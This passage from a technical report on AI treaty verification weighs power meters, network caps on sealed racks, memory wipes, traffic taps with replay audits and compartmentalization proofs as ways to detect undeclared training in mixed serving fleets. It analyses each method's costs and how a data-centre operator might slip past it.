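| Power panel | 110 | 9,100 | 26,000 | Nine a day |

The last column assumes that the verifier restarts the day-long test every morning, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. The restarts are necessary because weeks of windows without training would push the product so low that a later training run might never raise it to 1,000. A team of inspectors could handle five false alarms a week, but 2,100 a day would make the alarms worthless.

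Fewer meters mean fewer false alarms, but each meter then measures more unrelated work. In the simulation, the large run takes 90% of the power that goes to AI work. The reference run on 32,000 chips would fill about two of Meta's buildings and stand out just as much if the operator kept it together. It would be a smaller part of each meter's load if the operator spread it over more buildings. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the run's share to 20% and still detected it every time, but they filled the gap with small training and fine-tuning jobs. The result therefore doesn't show whether a meter could detect a small run when most of the power goes to serving.

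Readings on individual racks have a similar problem. At its peak, the imaginary fleet has 600,000 serving chips in about 8,300 racks. If a detector using the counters mistakes 3.1% of non-training work for training, it would wrongly flag about 255 racks at any moment. If 440 of the serving racks were secretly training, the detector would flag 435 of them along with about 240 that were only serving, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Repeated readings help if the errors are random. But a serving program that resembles training will probably resemble it every time, and the operator would have to explain it.

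Several kinds of harmless work resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI calculation with a regular cycle, user requests that arrive in regular waves, and a chip's own power controller. Three detectors each labelled every one of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. The researchers had measured the controller's effect on an Nvidia A100. They also expect some bulk inference to have a regular cycle. Bulk inference makes up 11% of the chip-hours in the invented daily declaration. A better detector would not solve this, because any detector treats two loads with the same power pattern alike. One of the five loads carried out every step of training and then discarded the result, so no power meter could distinguish it from real training.

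### Which training is it?

Most alarms in a mixed fleet would be of no use because they would correctly detect training that the company had already declared. In the invented declaration, the 350,000 chips assigned to recommendation training and research could set off alarms every day. The simulated building always contains four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, and the alarm threshold takes them into account. But together they use only 10% of the peak power, while the invented fleet has 35% of its chips in declared training. Meta's GEM, if it uses 4,000 GPUs, would fill about three switchboards and set off all three meters. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also find permitted training, and that it can't determine which run a signal belongs to or how large the run is.

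The length of the cycle might identify a run. An operator could declare a list of its jobs' cycle lengths, and the verifier could investigate any length not on the list. Gravitational-wave researchers similarly discard signals that match known interference from their instruments. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that the operator could take advantage of knowing the list.

Size would be a better test, but an electricity meter can't count operations. The energy it records is

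energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

and the meter gives only the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s and found that for one number format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A reading that fits a certain amount of declared work therefore also fits nearly twice as much. The researchers expressed the uncertainty as

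β = hidden operations that the meter cannot rule out / operations the chip could do in that time

In a test on real chips, β was at least 0.41, so the chip could do hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than honest work might. The worst-case bound is 1.16, which is above 1 because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

Further checks and assumptions lower the bound to 0.059, or 5.9%. The verifier would have to rerun the declared work on its own hardware and know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside. The hidden work would also have to resemble the language models in the test. Even in this best case, the reference run on 32,000 chips would fit within the bound, since it needs 3.2% of the fleet. This comparison is rough because the figures are for single chips, and the researchers have not worked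 out a version for a whole building.

Power measurements would be more useful for checking that racks declared as serving are not training than for enforcing a FLOP ceiling. If the measurements ruled out training on those racks, a training run could be hidden only among the 350,000 chips (about 4,900 racks) declared as training. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 440 diverted racks there, inspectors would need to examine 33 racks closely, compared with 94 if they sampled the whole fleet. The operator would lose some flexibility, because any serving racks it lent to training at night would have to join the group that inspectors examine closely.

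Reinforcement learning makes it harder to rule out training even on the serving racks, because chips that only generate attempts at a task don't perform the weight updates that would reveal training. The three studies report no results for reinforcement learning or recommendation models, although both would be routine work in a mixed fleet.

### Chips that these methods have not been tried on

All the real measurements in the three studies come from Nvidia hardware, and Rahman and Tajdari name Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the chips they did not test. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a TPU or on Meta's MTIA. The closest evidence is how well a detector trained on some GPUs works on others. Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and it labelled at least 99% of undisguised work correctly, whichever model they left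 out. A detector trained on a single data-centre GPU was right more than 90% of the time on other data-centre GPUs, but one trained on a single laptop or desktop GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A detector therefore works on a new chip when that chip resembles the ones it was trained on. A TPU has different circuits and software from a GPU, so the detector would probably need new training data at least, and the two eighth-generation TPUs might each need their own.

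Google's power data shows the basic cycle on its clusters, but it is less clear whether the simulated detector would find it. The detector searches for cycles that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, whereas Gan and Ranganathan mention swings "as frequently as every few seconds", some of which could be slower. A verifier could widen the search but would need longer recordings.

Operators are also reducing these swings for reasons unrelated to treaties. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) warns that swings at the wrong frequency could destabilise the grid and damage generators. Nvidia says the power smoothing in its newer racks cuts peak demand on the grid by up to 30%, and the power supply in *EasyRider* would make a training rack look like a slowly changing load from outside. If separate equipment does the smoothing, the verifier can put its meter between that equipment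 and the chips.

Google's method is harder to get around. Gan and Ranganathan describe a change to the TPU compiler that evens out the chips' activity during training. In their test, it cut the swings by nearly half and reduced performance by less than 1%. Because the smoothing happens on the chip itself, it affects the readings of every meter and probe, wherever the verifier puts them. A cut of that size might not matter much, since halving the signal near its usual frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points in the simulation. Removing 90% or more of the signal at the worst frequencies left detection at 45% to 63%. But Google could strengthen the smoothing with a software update, and the verifier would then have to measure normal activity again.

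Independent researchers could start to fill the gap without waiting for a treaty. Anyone can rent Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs and record whatever readings the cloud service provides. Clamping a probe around the cables requires physical access, which customers who now install TPUs in their own data centres could offer.

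## Could slower network links stop serving chips from training?

Power meters can detect training only after it has started. A verifier could also try to make training on serving chips impractical in advance by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. This interconnect cap would lengthen the breakout time.

### Why a cap would slow training and spare serving

Copies of a model in training have to pool their gradients after every step, while copies that serve users answer their prompts independently. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips into groups of perhaps a hundred, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links would carry prompts and answers easily but make a large training run take, for example, 100 times longer.

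Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that a member of MIRI's governance team supervised, calculate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. A gradient in a 16-bit format takes 2 bytes per weight, and each copy of the model sends one and receives one at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds,

training traffic = 2 × 671 billion × 2 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

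For serving, they assume that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token, and that 72 GPUs work together as one node:

serving traffic = 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Rounded to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. The step time is a guess, but the factor would still be 10,000 if steps took ten times longer.

Other estimates also put serving traffic low. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* spreads the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google reported in 2025 over roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, and gets about 20 kB per second for a rack of 100. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks can serve a model with a trillion weights, and that memory speed, not the network, limits them. It assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of that size.

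### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small version of the cap. They rented two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, ran several kinds of work on them, and recorded the traffic between the machines:

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Standard training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Training that exchanges updates every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB per second, with nothing in between |
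| Image generation | Bursts of up to 0.7 MB per second |
| Text serving | About 10 kB per second |

The chosen cap of 1 MB per second let all the serving through and would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The low-communication training run moved about 100 GB in total, compared with more than 10 TB for standard training, but it was still clearly distinguishable from serving.

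Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limitations. The monitoring program ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily have falsified the program's reports. The program took a reading every 15 seconds and watched only the main network connection. The models were small, and the tests left out research experiments and non-AI work. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the cap, so an operator would need either an exception for loading or a trusted server that releases only approved weights.

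The cap may also be too low for production. The team estimates that a busy 72-GPU node serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB per second, which exceeds the cap. The image test reached 70% of the cap with one request every two seconds, and a large machine would handle far more requests. The team regards its cap as specific to its setup and expects verifiers and operators to negotiate their own.

### Sealed racks

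Lucid Computing published a stricter design for whole data centres in August 2026 but has not yet built it. Each rack of 72 GPUs would be a sealed unit just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, which Lucid assumes has 6 trillion weights. A device at the rack's edge would limit outside traffic to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB per second) in each direction. A router that both sides have agreed on would send every request to a random rack, so the racks couldn't address one another. Cameras, custom enclosures and spot checks would guard against hidden cables and wireless links.

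The limit leaves enough bandwidth for legitimate serving. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack at full load would receive 5 to 6 MB of text per second, or 30 to 60 MB per second if many requests contained images.

Sealing hampers the training of very large models mainly because of memory. The company considers a new model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the largest one it permits. Training it takes 480 TB of memory, but a rack has only 30.5 TB, even counting the slower memory beside the GPUs. The model would have to span at least 16 racks, which would pass intermediate results back and forth for every token. The slowdown is then

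slowdown = (data a rack must exchange at full speed / cap) × routing penalty

At full speed, a rack could train on 12,000 tokens per second, and each token would require sending about 1 MB between racks. That makes about 11.8 GB per second, 94 times the cap. Random routing multiplies the slowdown by 16, to about 1,500-fold, because only one rack in 16 can use any given piece of data. If the operator could shrink the data fourfold, the slowdown would be about 370-fold. Lucid Computing quotes a minimum of about 350-fold.

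In the imaginary fleet, 100,000 diverted chips would need 28 years for the reference run at that rate, compared with 29 days without a cap. But the figure comes from the same AI-generated appendix as the reference run, the company has a commercial interest in the answer, and nobody has tried to defeat the design in a test. In the appendix, the slowdown falls to about 140-fold if two unproven training techniques both work. It falls to about 25-fold, or two years for the same run, if the operator controls which racks sit behind which router. The company therefore wants inspectors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. A cap ten times higher would make every slowdown ten times smaller.

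The design has a larger gap for models no bigger than those already in service. At 8 bytes per weight, the GPU memory of one rack could hold the training state of a model with 1.7 trillion weights, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1. One rack can reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 40 days with no outside traffic, so no cap on network speed could enforce that ceiling. Lucid Computing excludes such runs from its estimate, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one rack. It would leave all of these to later checks on the content of the traffic.

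### Training that communicates less

Researchers have worked for years on training that needs less communication, mostly to cope with chip failures and to combine distant data centres. In the best-known family of methods, DiLoCo, groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally. Google, where much of this work began, is adapting it to its fleet. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion weights on TPUs with about 100 times less bandwidth than the standard method. The models did about as well on tests as ones Google trained in the standard way.

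A hundredfold saving would leave most of the gap between training and serving. The essay on slowing AI training estimates that current methods could save at least 1,000 times by exchanging updates less often and at least 100 times by compressing them. If the two savings multiplied fully, they would close the whole gap of 100,000 times in the DeepSeek-R1 example, but nobody has shown that at frontier scale.

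Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what slow connections would cost a developer. The paper simulates a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on many small sites, each with at most the power of 16 H100s, over about two years. It concerns secret sites on ordinary internet connections, not sealed racks in a declared data centre, but the speeds cover the range of the proposed caps:

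| Connection speed of each site | Cheapest hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster, which would cost roughly $10 million. Lucid Computing's cap matches the top row, where the extra cost is only about 30%. Random routing might increase that cost. The company believes its design would still stop several racks from combining efficiently on a smaller model, but it gives no estimate. The cap of 1 MB per second (8 megabits per second) is slightly below the bottom row, where training costs more than 250 times as much as in a single cluster.

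The two analyses disagree so widely because they consider models of different sizes. Rahman considers models with 91 to 310 billion weights, which fit on a few machines, whereas Lucid Computing's example model doesn't fit in a dozen racks. So a cap of 1 gigabit per second might stop an operator from training a giant new model but do little to prevent training one of moderate size.

Rahman's numbers are uncertain too. The largest published run of this kind trained a model with 72.7 billion weights using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights. Costs rise less steeply when sites are larger, which would help an operator whose racks or pods are bigger than the simulated sites.

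A cap on link speed is even less effective against reinforcement learning. If generating the model's attempts takes 90% of the computation, the cap slows only the remaining 10%. The operator still has to send the updated weights to the serving racks, which a tight cap would slow. The times below assume 1 byte per weight for the language models, 5 TB for the lookup tables of a recommendation model, and 2 bytes per weight for the advertising model's gradient.

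| Data to send to one rack | At 100 kB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 125 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion weights (DeepSeek-R1) | 78 days | 8 days | 1.5 hours |
| 6 trillion weights | 1.9 years | 69 days | 13 hours |
| Lookup tables of a recommendation model | 1.6 years | 58 days | 11 hours |
| One gradient, advertising model with 300 million weights | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |

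According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, delays of a few hours between weight updates would probably do little harm to reinforcement learning. If so, Lucid Computing's cap would slow this training somewhat but not stop it. A cap of 1 MB per second would be a serious obstacle for a model with trillions of weights, but much less of one for a small specialised model.

### Where would the cap go on a TPU pod?

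Lucid Computing's rack of 72 GPUs is a convenient place for a cap because Nvidia sells it as a unit with fast links inside. A pod of Google's 8t or Ironwood chips is more than a hundred times larger, and a cap at the pod's edge would leave all of its built-in links at full speed. Some older pods are smaller. Rahman lists 8,960 chips per pod for the TPU v5p but only 256 for the v5e and v6e.

With the chip-hours worked out for the imaginary fleet, a sealed group with no outside communication would need these times for a training run:

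| Chips in the group | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (one rack) | 40 days | 11 years | 110 years |
| 1,024 (active chips in an 8i pod) | 3 days | 9 months | 8 years |
| 9,600 (an 8t pod) | 7 hours | 30 days | 10 months |

Google's chips are probably slower than the hypothetical ones, so real runs would take longer, perhaps twice as long. Even then, a single large pod could finish an improvement run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. With bandwidth capped at the pod's edge, the reference run would take one pod more than a year. That might give inspectors enough time to find it, but several pods using low-communication training methods could shorten the run.

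A verifier would probably want smaller groups. In the 8t, optical switches join blocks of 64 chips, and Google could disconnect the switches and seal each block. A block has 13.8 TB of main memory, almost exactly as much as the GPUs in Lucid Computing's rack, so it could hold the same 6-trillion-weight model. Google would have to disconnect the switches physically, because its software can regroup the blocks in about ten seconds.

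Dividing the 8i serving chips into small blocks would be more awkward, because their Boardfly network suits large models that spread their work over many chips. Small blocks would lose that advantage, and answers might take longer or cost more. The delay would depend on the size of the model, and only Google has the measurements to calculate it.

### Search and advertising

Neither the prototype nor Lucid Computing's analysis includes a recommendation model, although ranking ads and videos is the main work of some mixed fleets. The effect of a cap on these models depends largely on where their lookup tables sit. If a model's tables fit inside one sealed group, only the request and the resulting scores cross the boundary. If the tables span several groups, the rows that the model looks up cross it as well:

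lookup traffic = ads scored per second × rows per ad × bytes per row × share of rows stored elsewhere

Suppose a rack scores 100,000 ads per second and looks up 100 rows of 200 bytes for each. If all the rows were stored outside the rack, it would have to receive 2 GB per second, 16 times Lucid Computing's cap and 2,000 times the prototype's. With the tables inside the rack, and 8 bytes per ad for its identifier and score, the traffic would be less than 1 MB per second. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that ad serving could work under a cap if the operator kept each model's tables in one rack. Tables of several terabytes would fit in a rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory. Meta's GEM has trillions of weights in its tables, which at 4 bytes each could fill or exceed that memory.

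Search raises a different problem because the model often has to read the documents it ranks. If a query involves 50 web pages of 10 kB each, or 0.5 MB in total, a cap of 1 MB per second would allow two queries a second, and a cap of 125 MB per second would allow 250. Lucid Computing expects that text generation, classification and re-ranking of search results would need fairly little new engineering. Programs that read directly from a company's data stores would need much more, because something outside the rack would have to fetch the data and send it in as part of a request.

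The tables also change constantly. Sending a new 5 TB copy to each serving rack takes 11 hours under Lucid Computing's cap, so a full daily update would barely be practical. At 1 MB per second, it would take almost two months. Operators could save time by sending only the rows that had changed. A verifier could exempt a chat assistant's model loading from the cap by checking the weights against an approved list. Advertising weights change too often for such a list to include the latest ones, and exempting them anyway would also let an operator deliver the results of forbidden training.

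Training these models inside a sealed rack looks more feasible. By Rahman's figures for complete pods, the 128 TPU v4 chips in Google's advertising study have about 35 petaFLOPS of 16-bit speed and 4 TB of memory, while a rack of 72 newer GPUs has 162 petaFLOPS and 13.8 TB. A job of that size would fit in one rack, and the verifier would not need to see what the job was. Power measurements, by contrast, would flag the job and then require an explanation. Splitting the job across several racks in the standard way would be impractical, since even a small advertising model's gradient takes 5 seconds to send under the looser cap.

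GEM is too large to train in sealed racks, so Meta would have to leave a large block of chips unsealed. The verifier would have to check by other means that only GEM was using them. In the imaginary fleet, the 350,000 chips for recommendation training and research might all remain unsealed. Much like reliable power measurements, the cap would then narrow the search for a diverted cluster to about 4,900 racks.

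### What the operator would lose

An operator with sealed racks could no longer switch serving chips to training at night, as DeepSeek does. In the imaginary fleet, the night-time dip in demand frees 2.7 million chip-hours a day. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that time is worth about $5 million a day, or $1.9 billion a year. The operator would not lose all of that, since sealed racks could still do bulk inference at night, but it would need other chips for the training it used to do in those hours.

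Douillard and colleagues at Google trained a model with 2 billion weights while extra TPUs joined for part of the run, to imitate a daily cycle of demand. With twice as many chips during half of the computation, the run took 25% less time, and with four times as many it took 38% less. Doubling the chips saved no time with the standard method, because reorganising the run used up the gain. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) studies how to schedule such a run's data exchanges on a network that production services also use. Borrowing serving chips for training is therefore becoming more useful to operators as treaty designers propose to forbid it, and a company that gave it up would lose more in the future than it would now.

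Unsealed chips could help with serving in busy hours, but sealed chips could not join a training run until inspectors unsealed them. The operator would therefore have a reason to seal as few racks as possible and keep a large unsealed reserve, which would worry the verifier. To limit that reserve, negotiators could set a minimum number of sealed racks based on average demand.

Lucid Computing's design would also restrict software. A rack may only answer requests, so web searches and code run by AI agents would have to happen elsewhere. Engineers could not log in to fix a problem or install a package. Random routing would also increase the computation needed to answer users' requests, because later messages in a conversation would usually go to a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. The company says the effect on performance needs more research.

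### Wiping memory between uses

A slow link limits how fast a rack can receive or send training updates, but a patient operator could let them build up over weeks. A verifier could prevent this by having the operator erase the rack's memory at intervals and then load only approved weights. The most data that could accumulate from outside is then

data received = cap × time between wipes

With a daily wipe, a rack under the 1 MB cap could receive at most 86 GB between wipes, about 1.4% of a model with 6 trillion weights. Under Lucid Computing's cap, it could receive 10.8 TB, more than the whole model, so a daily wipe would add little protection.

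The verifier also needs proof that the operator has erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method in which the verifier sends a short random number and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill all of its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are right, the memory must be full of the new data, so nothing else can remain. The operator has to wipe the whole system at once, since it could otherwise move old data from one part to another. The engineers started with a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. They then moved to a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs.

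Disks were the slowest part to wipe. In Amodo Design's test, a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling 15 TB would take about 24 hours for a system built on Nvidia's GB200, the chip in Lucid Computing's racks. Amodo extrapolated this figure from one drive and did not wipe a rack, and writing to several drives at once might shorten the time. Without the disks, the company estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes. It had published different timings before it found a mistake in its security calculation.

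Supporters of wiping have replied that the operator could keep the disks outside the rack and reload the approved weights over a fast link that the verifier controls. Some also suggest filling the memory with random data from the verifier's own servers, over the fast network that training would otherwise use. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed Amodo Design assumes for a regular link, filling a rack's 30.5 TB of memory would take about ten minutes. Both replies depend on a fast connection into the rack, which the cap is supposed to remove, so the verifier would have to make sure that the connection carried only random data and approved weights.

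A rack cannot serve while it is being wiped, so a 24-hour wipe every week would reduce its capacity by 14%. A daily 43-minute wipe would reduce it by 3%, and the operator could probably schedule the wipe at night. The essay on slowing AI training recommends wiping every few minutes to obstruct reinforcement learning. That is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes, and a ten-minute wipe would leave almost no time for serving.

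Wiping also works poorly for advertising models. A rack that serves a chat assistant can reload the same registered weights every morning, but a rack that ranks ads has to reload tables that changed the day before. Restoring an approved copy of the tables would satisfy the verifier, but the operator would be choosing ads with out-of-date information until the new rows arrived over the capped network link.

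## Can the workloads themselves be checked without exposing users or trade secrets?

Traffic caps and memory wipes treat all incoming data alike, because they depend only on its volume. A verifier could instead check what the data contains. The operator would record everything that entered and left its chips, and a sealed computer would later repeat a random sample of the work to see whether the declared model turned the recorded input into the recorded output. In principle, this could distinguish an advertising model's daily update from a frontier model's weights, which neither a power meter nor a cap can do. But the records contain people's searches and messages, and repeating the work requires the company's most valuable software.

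### From the cable to the replay

The most detailed design is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The design places a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, at a point where the operator has already decrypted users' requests.

The operator could hide a message in some of a data packet's technical fields, such as freely chosen connection numbers, so the gateway first overwrites those fields with random values. To keep either side from choosing the values, the operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number before receiving the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could encode a message in their timing.

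The gateway then computes a hash of each group of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. The operator keeps the underlying data but is committed to it, since any later change to a record would change its hash.

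Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator loads that data into a sealed audit cluster, which checks it against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the output. Cankaya and colleagues leave this last stage to other researchers and calculate only how much sampling it needs. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

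| Record | Operator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and user histories | Keeps them | Does not see them |
| Model weights and code | Keeps them | Holds a hash |
| Hashes of the traffic and their times of arrival | Has a copy | Keeps them |
| Sampled records | Loads them into the audit cluster | Learns whether they passed |

The operator has to store a lot of data, but not an impractical amount. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 256 serving GPUs write about 385,000 tokens per second and that the usual format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of packaging. At that rate, the imaginary fleet's 11.7 million serving chip-hours a day would produce 63 trillion tokens and 16 petabytes of traffic. Nearly all of that is repeated packaging. The text alone, at about 4 bytes per token, comes to roughly 250 terabytes.

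### Where the taps go and what they cost

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site itself. Even with a hundred times more traffic than expected, a site with 200,000 GPUs would need only about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers. These would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Stock exchanges already use similar devices, and the German exchange has dozens of them to record every trade.

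Taps inside the data centre cost more. Taps on the links to storage add 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the site, and taps on the links between groups of chips add 0.2% to 1.5%. If the imaginary fleet cost as much per chip as Colossus 1, taps at its edges would cost about $4 million, and taps between its groups of chips would cost $90 million to $700 million. The links between chips also carry too much traffic to record in full, so the verifier would have to sample it.

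Nobody has yet built the ICML design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at 39 megabits per second, far below the speed of a real link, and expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Ulyssean built a physical prototype of a simpler tap in 2025, and Amodo built one in 2026, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one of Google's large pods without any of its traffic crossing a tap placed between pods. Taps on the storage network would help because they show which models a group of chips loads, which datasets it reads and when it saves a checkpoint. A checkpoint that matches no declared job would be strong evidence of an undeclared run, and it would appear during the run.

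A tap at the edge of the data centre provides evidence later, when the finished weights leave. Suppose the operator tries to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model among the 250 terabytes of text the fleet sends that day. About 0.4% of the records are then false, and 750 random challenges have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator spreads the weights over a month, each day's share is smaller but the verifier has more days to check, so 750 challenges a day are still enough. Governments would learn of the violation only after the model existed, and would have little time to stop it from leaving.

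### What a mismatch proves

If the operator's data doesn't match the hash, the operator has changed or lost a record, or some equipment has failed. If the data matches but the replay gives a different answer, the chips may have used another model, other software or an input that the operator didn't record, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory. Neither mismatch shows intent on its own.

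Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats the difficulty of telling malfunctions from cheating as a serious weakness. Random checks deter less if the operator can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating. The paper recommends testing the system first to learn what false alarms look like, then agreeing on steps that reveal progressively more information until the parties know the cause. If one honest record in 10,000 failed its replay, 3,200 challenges a day would produce a false alarm about every three days, which seems manageable. Chance errors should also be scattered across the fleet, whereas a diverted group of racks would probably fail repeatedly.

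A match shows that the declared model could have produced this answer from this input, but not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate checks on how busy the chips were.

### Making results repeat exactly

Replay works only if the same calculation gives the same result each time, and on AI chips it doesn't always. Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a chip rounds to whole numbers, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 1, and adding that to 100 gives 101. In a real model, the order can depend on which other users' requests the chip handles in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which word the model produces next.

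A replay that tolerates such differences also lets the operator hide some data in its choice among the answers that would pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bit per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs writing 2,000 tokens per second each could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The imaginary fleet, with its 63 trillion tokens a day, could leak about 0.8 terabytes daily. These totals assume that the operator controls every answer, but this is by far the largest leak in the design, since faked hardware failures could carry only about 1 kilobit per day.

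The remedy is to make the results exactly repeatable. Many serving programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch are the same, so the operator could log those conditions and recreate them. DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results even when the batch changes. It reports a minimal loss of speed, while Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reports a loss of about 5%. In the imaginary fleet, a 5% loss would equal the capacity of about 30,000 serving chips, almost as many as the slowest reference run uses.

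Exact repetition normally also requires the same type of chip, and the verifier can get TPUs only from Google. Cankaya and colleagues suggest either replaying the work on the operator's own hardware, monitored by additional taps, or imitating the hardware in software. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to compute with whole numbers instead of rounded ones, so that any machine gives the same result. Its test model, OLMoE, has only 7 billion weights. An operator would also have to convert its products to whole-number arithmetic and check that they still worked as well.

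### Compartmentalization

Replay shows that the declared program turned a recorded input into a recorded output, but the program could itself be doing training. A verifier that read the code might be able to tell. However, no procedure can correctly classify every possible program, and the operator would want to keep its code private. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026), also an ICML paper, proposes a test that doesn't require reading the code. The verifier checks whether the operator can divide all the work into small, independent pieces:

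output = frozen model (input)

with a limit on the size of each input, the size of each output and the amount of computation between them. The frozen model consists of weights and code to which the operator has committed in advance. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to pass the test.

A training step needs far more input than a request to a model. A million-token request takes about 2 MB, at 2 bytes per token. A training step also needs the current weights and the running averages that guide the next update. For a model like Kimi K3, one of the largest with public weights, these total 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the request. They change at every step, so they can't be part of the frozen model. The operator also couldn't present the whole run as one piece,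 because even a run on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than current pre-training runs, would need a million times as much input and computation as the million-token request.

An operator might try to divide the table multiplications in a training run into pieces that are small enough. A 2 MB input can hold two tables of about 700 by 700 numbers, and multiplying them takes about 700 million operations. If the chips kept nothing between pieces except the frozen model, then

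data needed = (10²⁷ / 7 × 10⁸) × 2 MB ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ bytes

for the reference run. With Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB per second, the 8,300 serving racks in the imaginary fleet would need more than 80,000 years to receive that much. If the input limit rose a thousandfold to 2 GB, perhaps to allow video, the time would fall to about 2,700 years. Without the cap, at the 400 GB per second that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives for the fast links between racks, it would be about 27 years with the small limit and ten months with the large one. So the argument holds up well for large training runs, but it needs tight limits on both the pieces and the traffic.

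Compartmentalization also catches low-communication training, which caps miss. In this kind of training, each group updates its own copy of the model. Any output that depends on that copy fails the replay, because the replay uses only the frozen model and the input.

The test has gaps. A group of chips that sends nothing out has no outputs to replay, so a run inside one large pod would be invisible until its results left. The tapped groups therefore have to be small. The test also permits adjustments to a model that are small enough to fit inside one request. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning pass too, and the operator can update the weights on other chips. The operator must then freeze a new model after each update, so the test's effectiveness against reinforcement learning depends on how often the treaty allows that.

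### Proofs that reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The operator could prove that a committed model turned a certain input into a certain output without showing the verifier the model. The verifier would then need neither the sealed audit cluster nor a trusted replay machine.

The price is computation. In an informal experiment on very small models, proving one output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. That looks prohibitive, but the verifier needs proofs for only a random sample of tokens. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its serving capacity for proofs, then

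share of tokens proved = 0.001 / 1,000,000 = one in a billion

which for the imaginary fleet is about 63,000 tokens a day. An operator could expect to send about a billion false tokens, or 4 GB of text, before one of them came up for proof. That is far too little to carry a frontier model.

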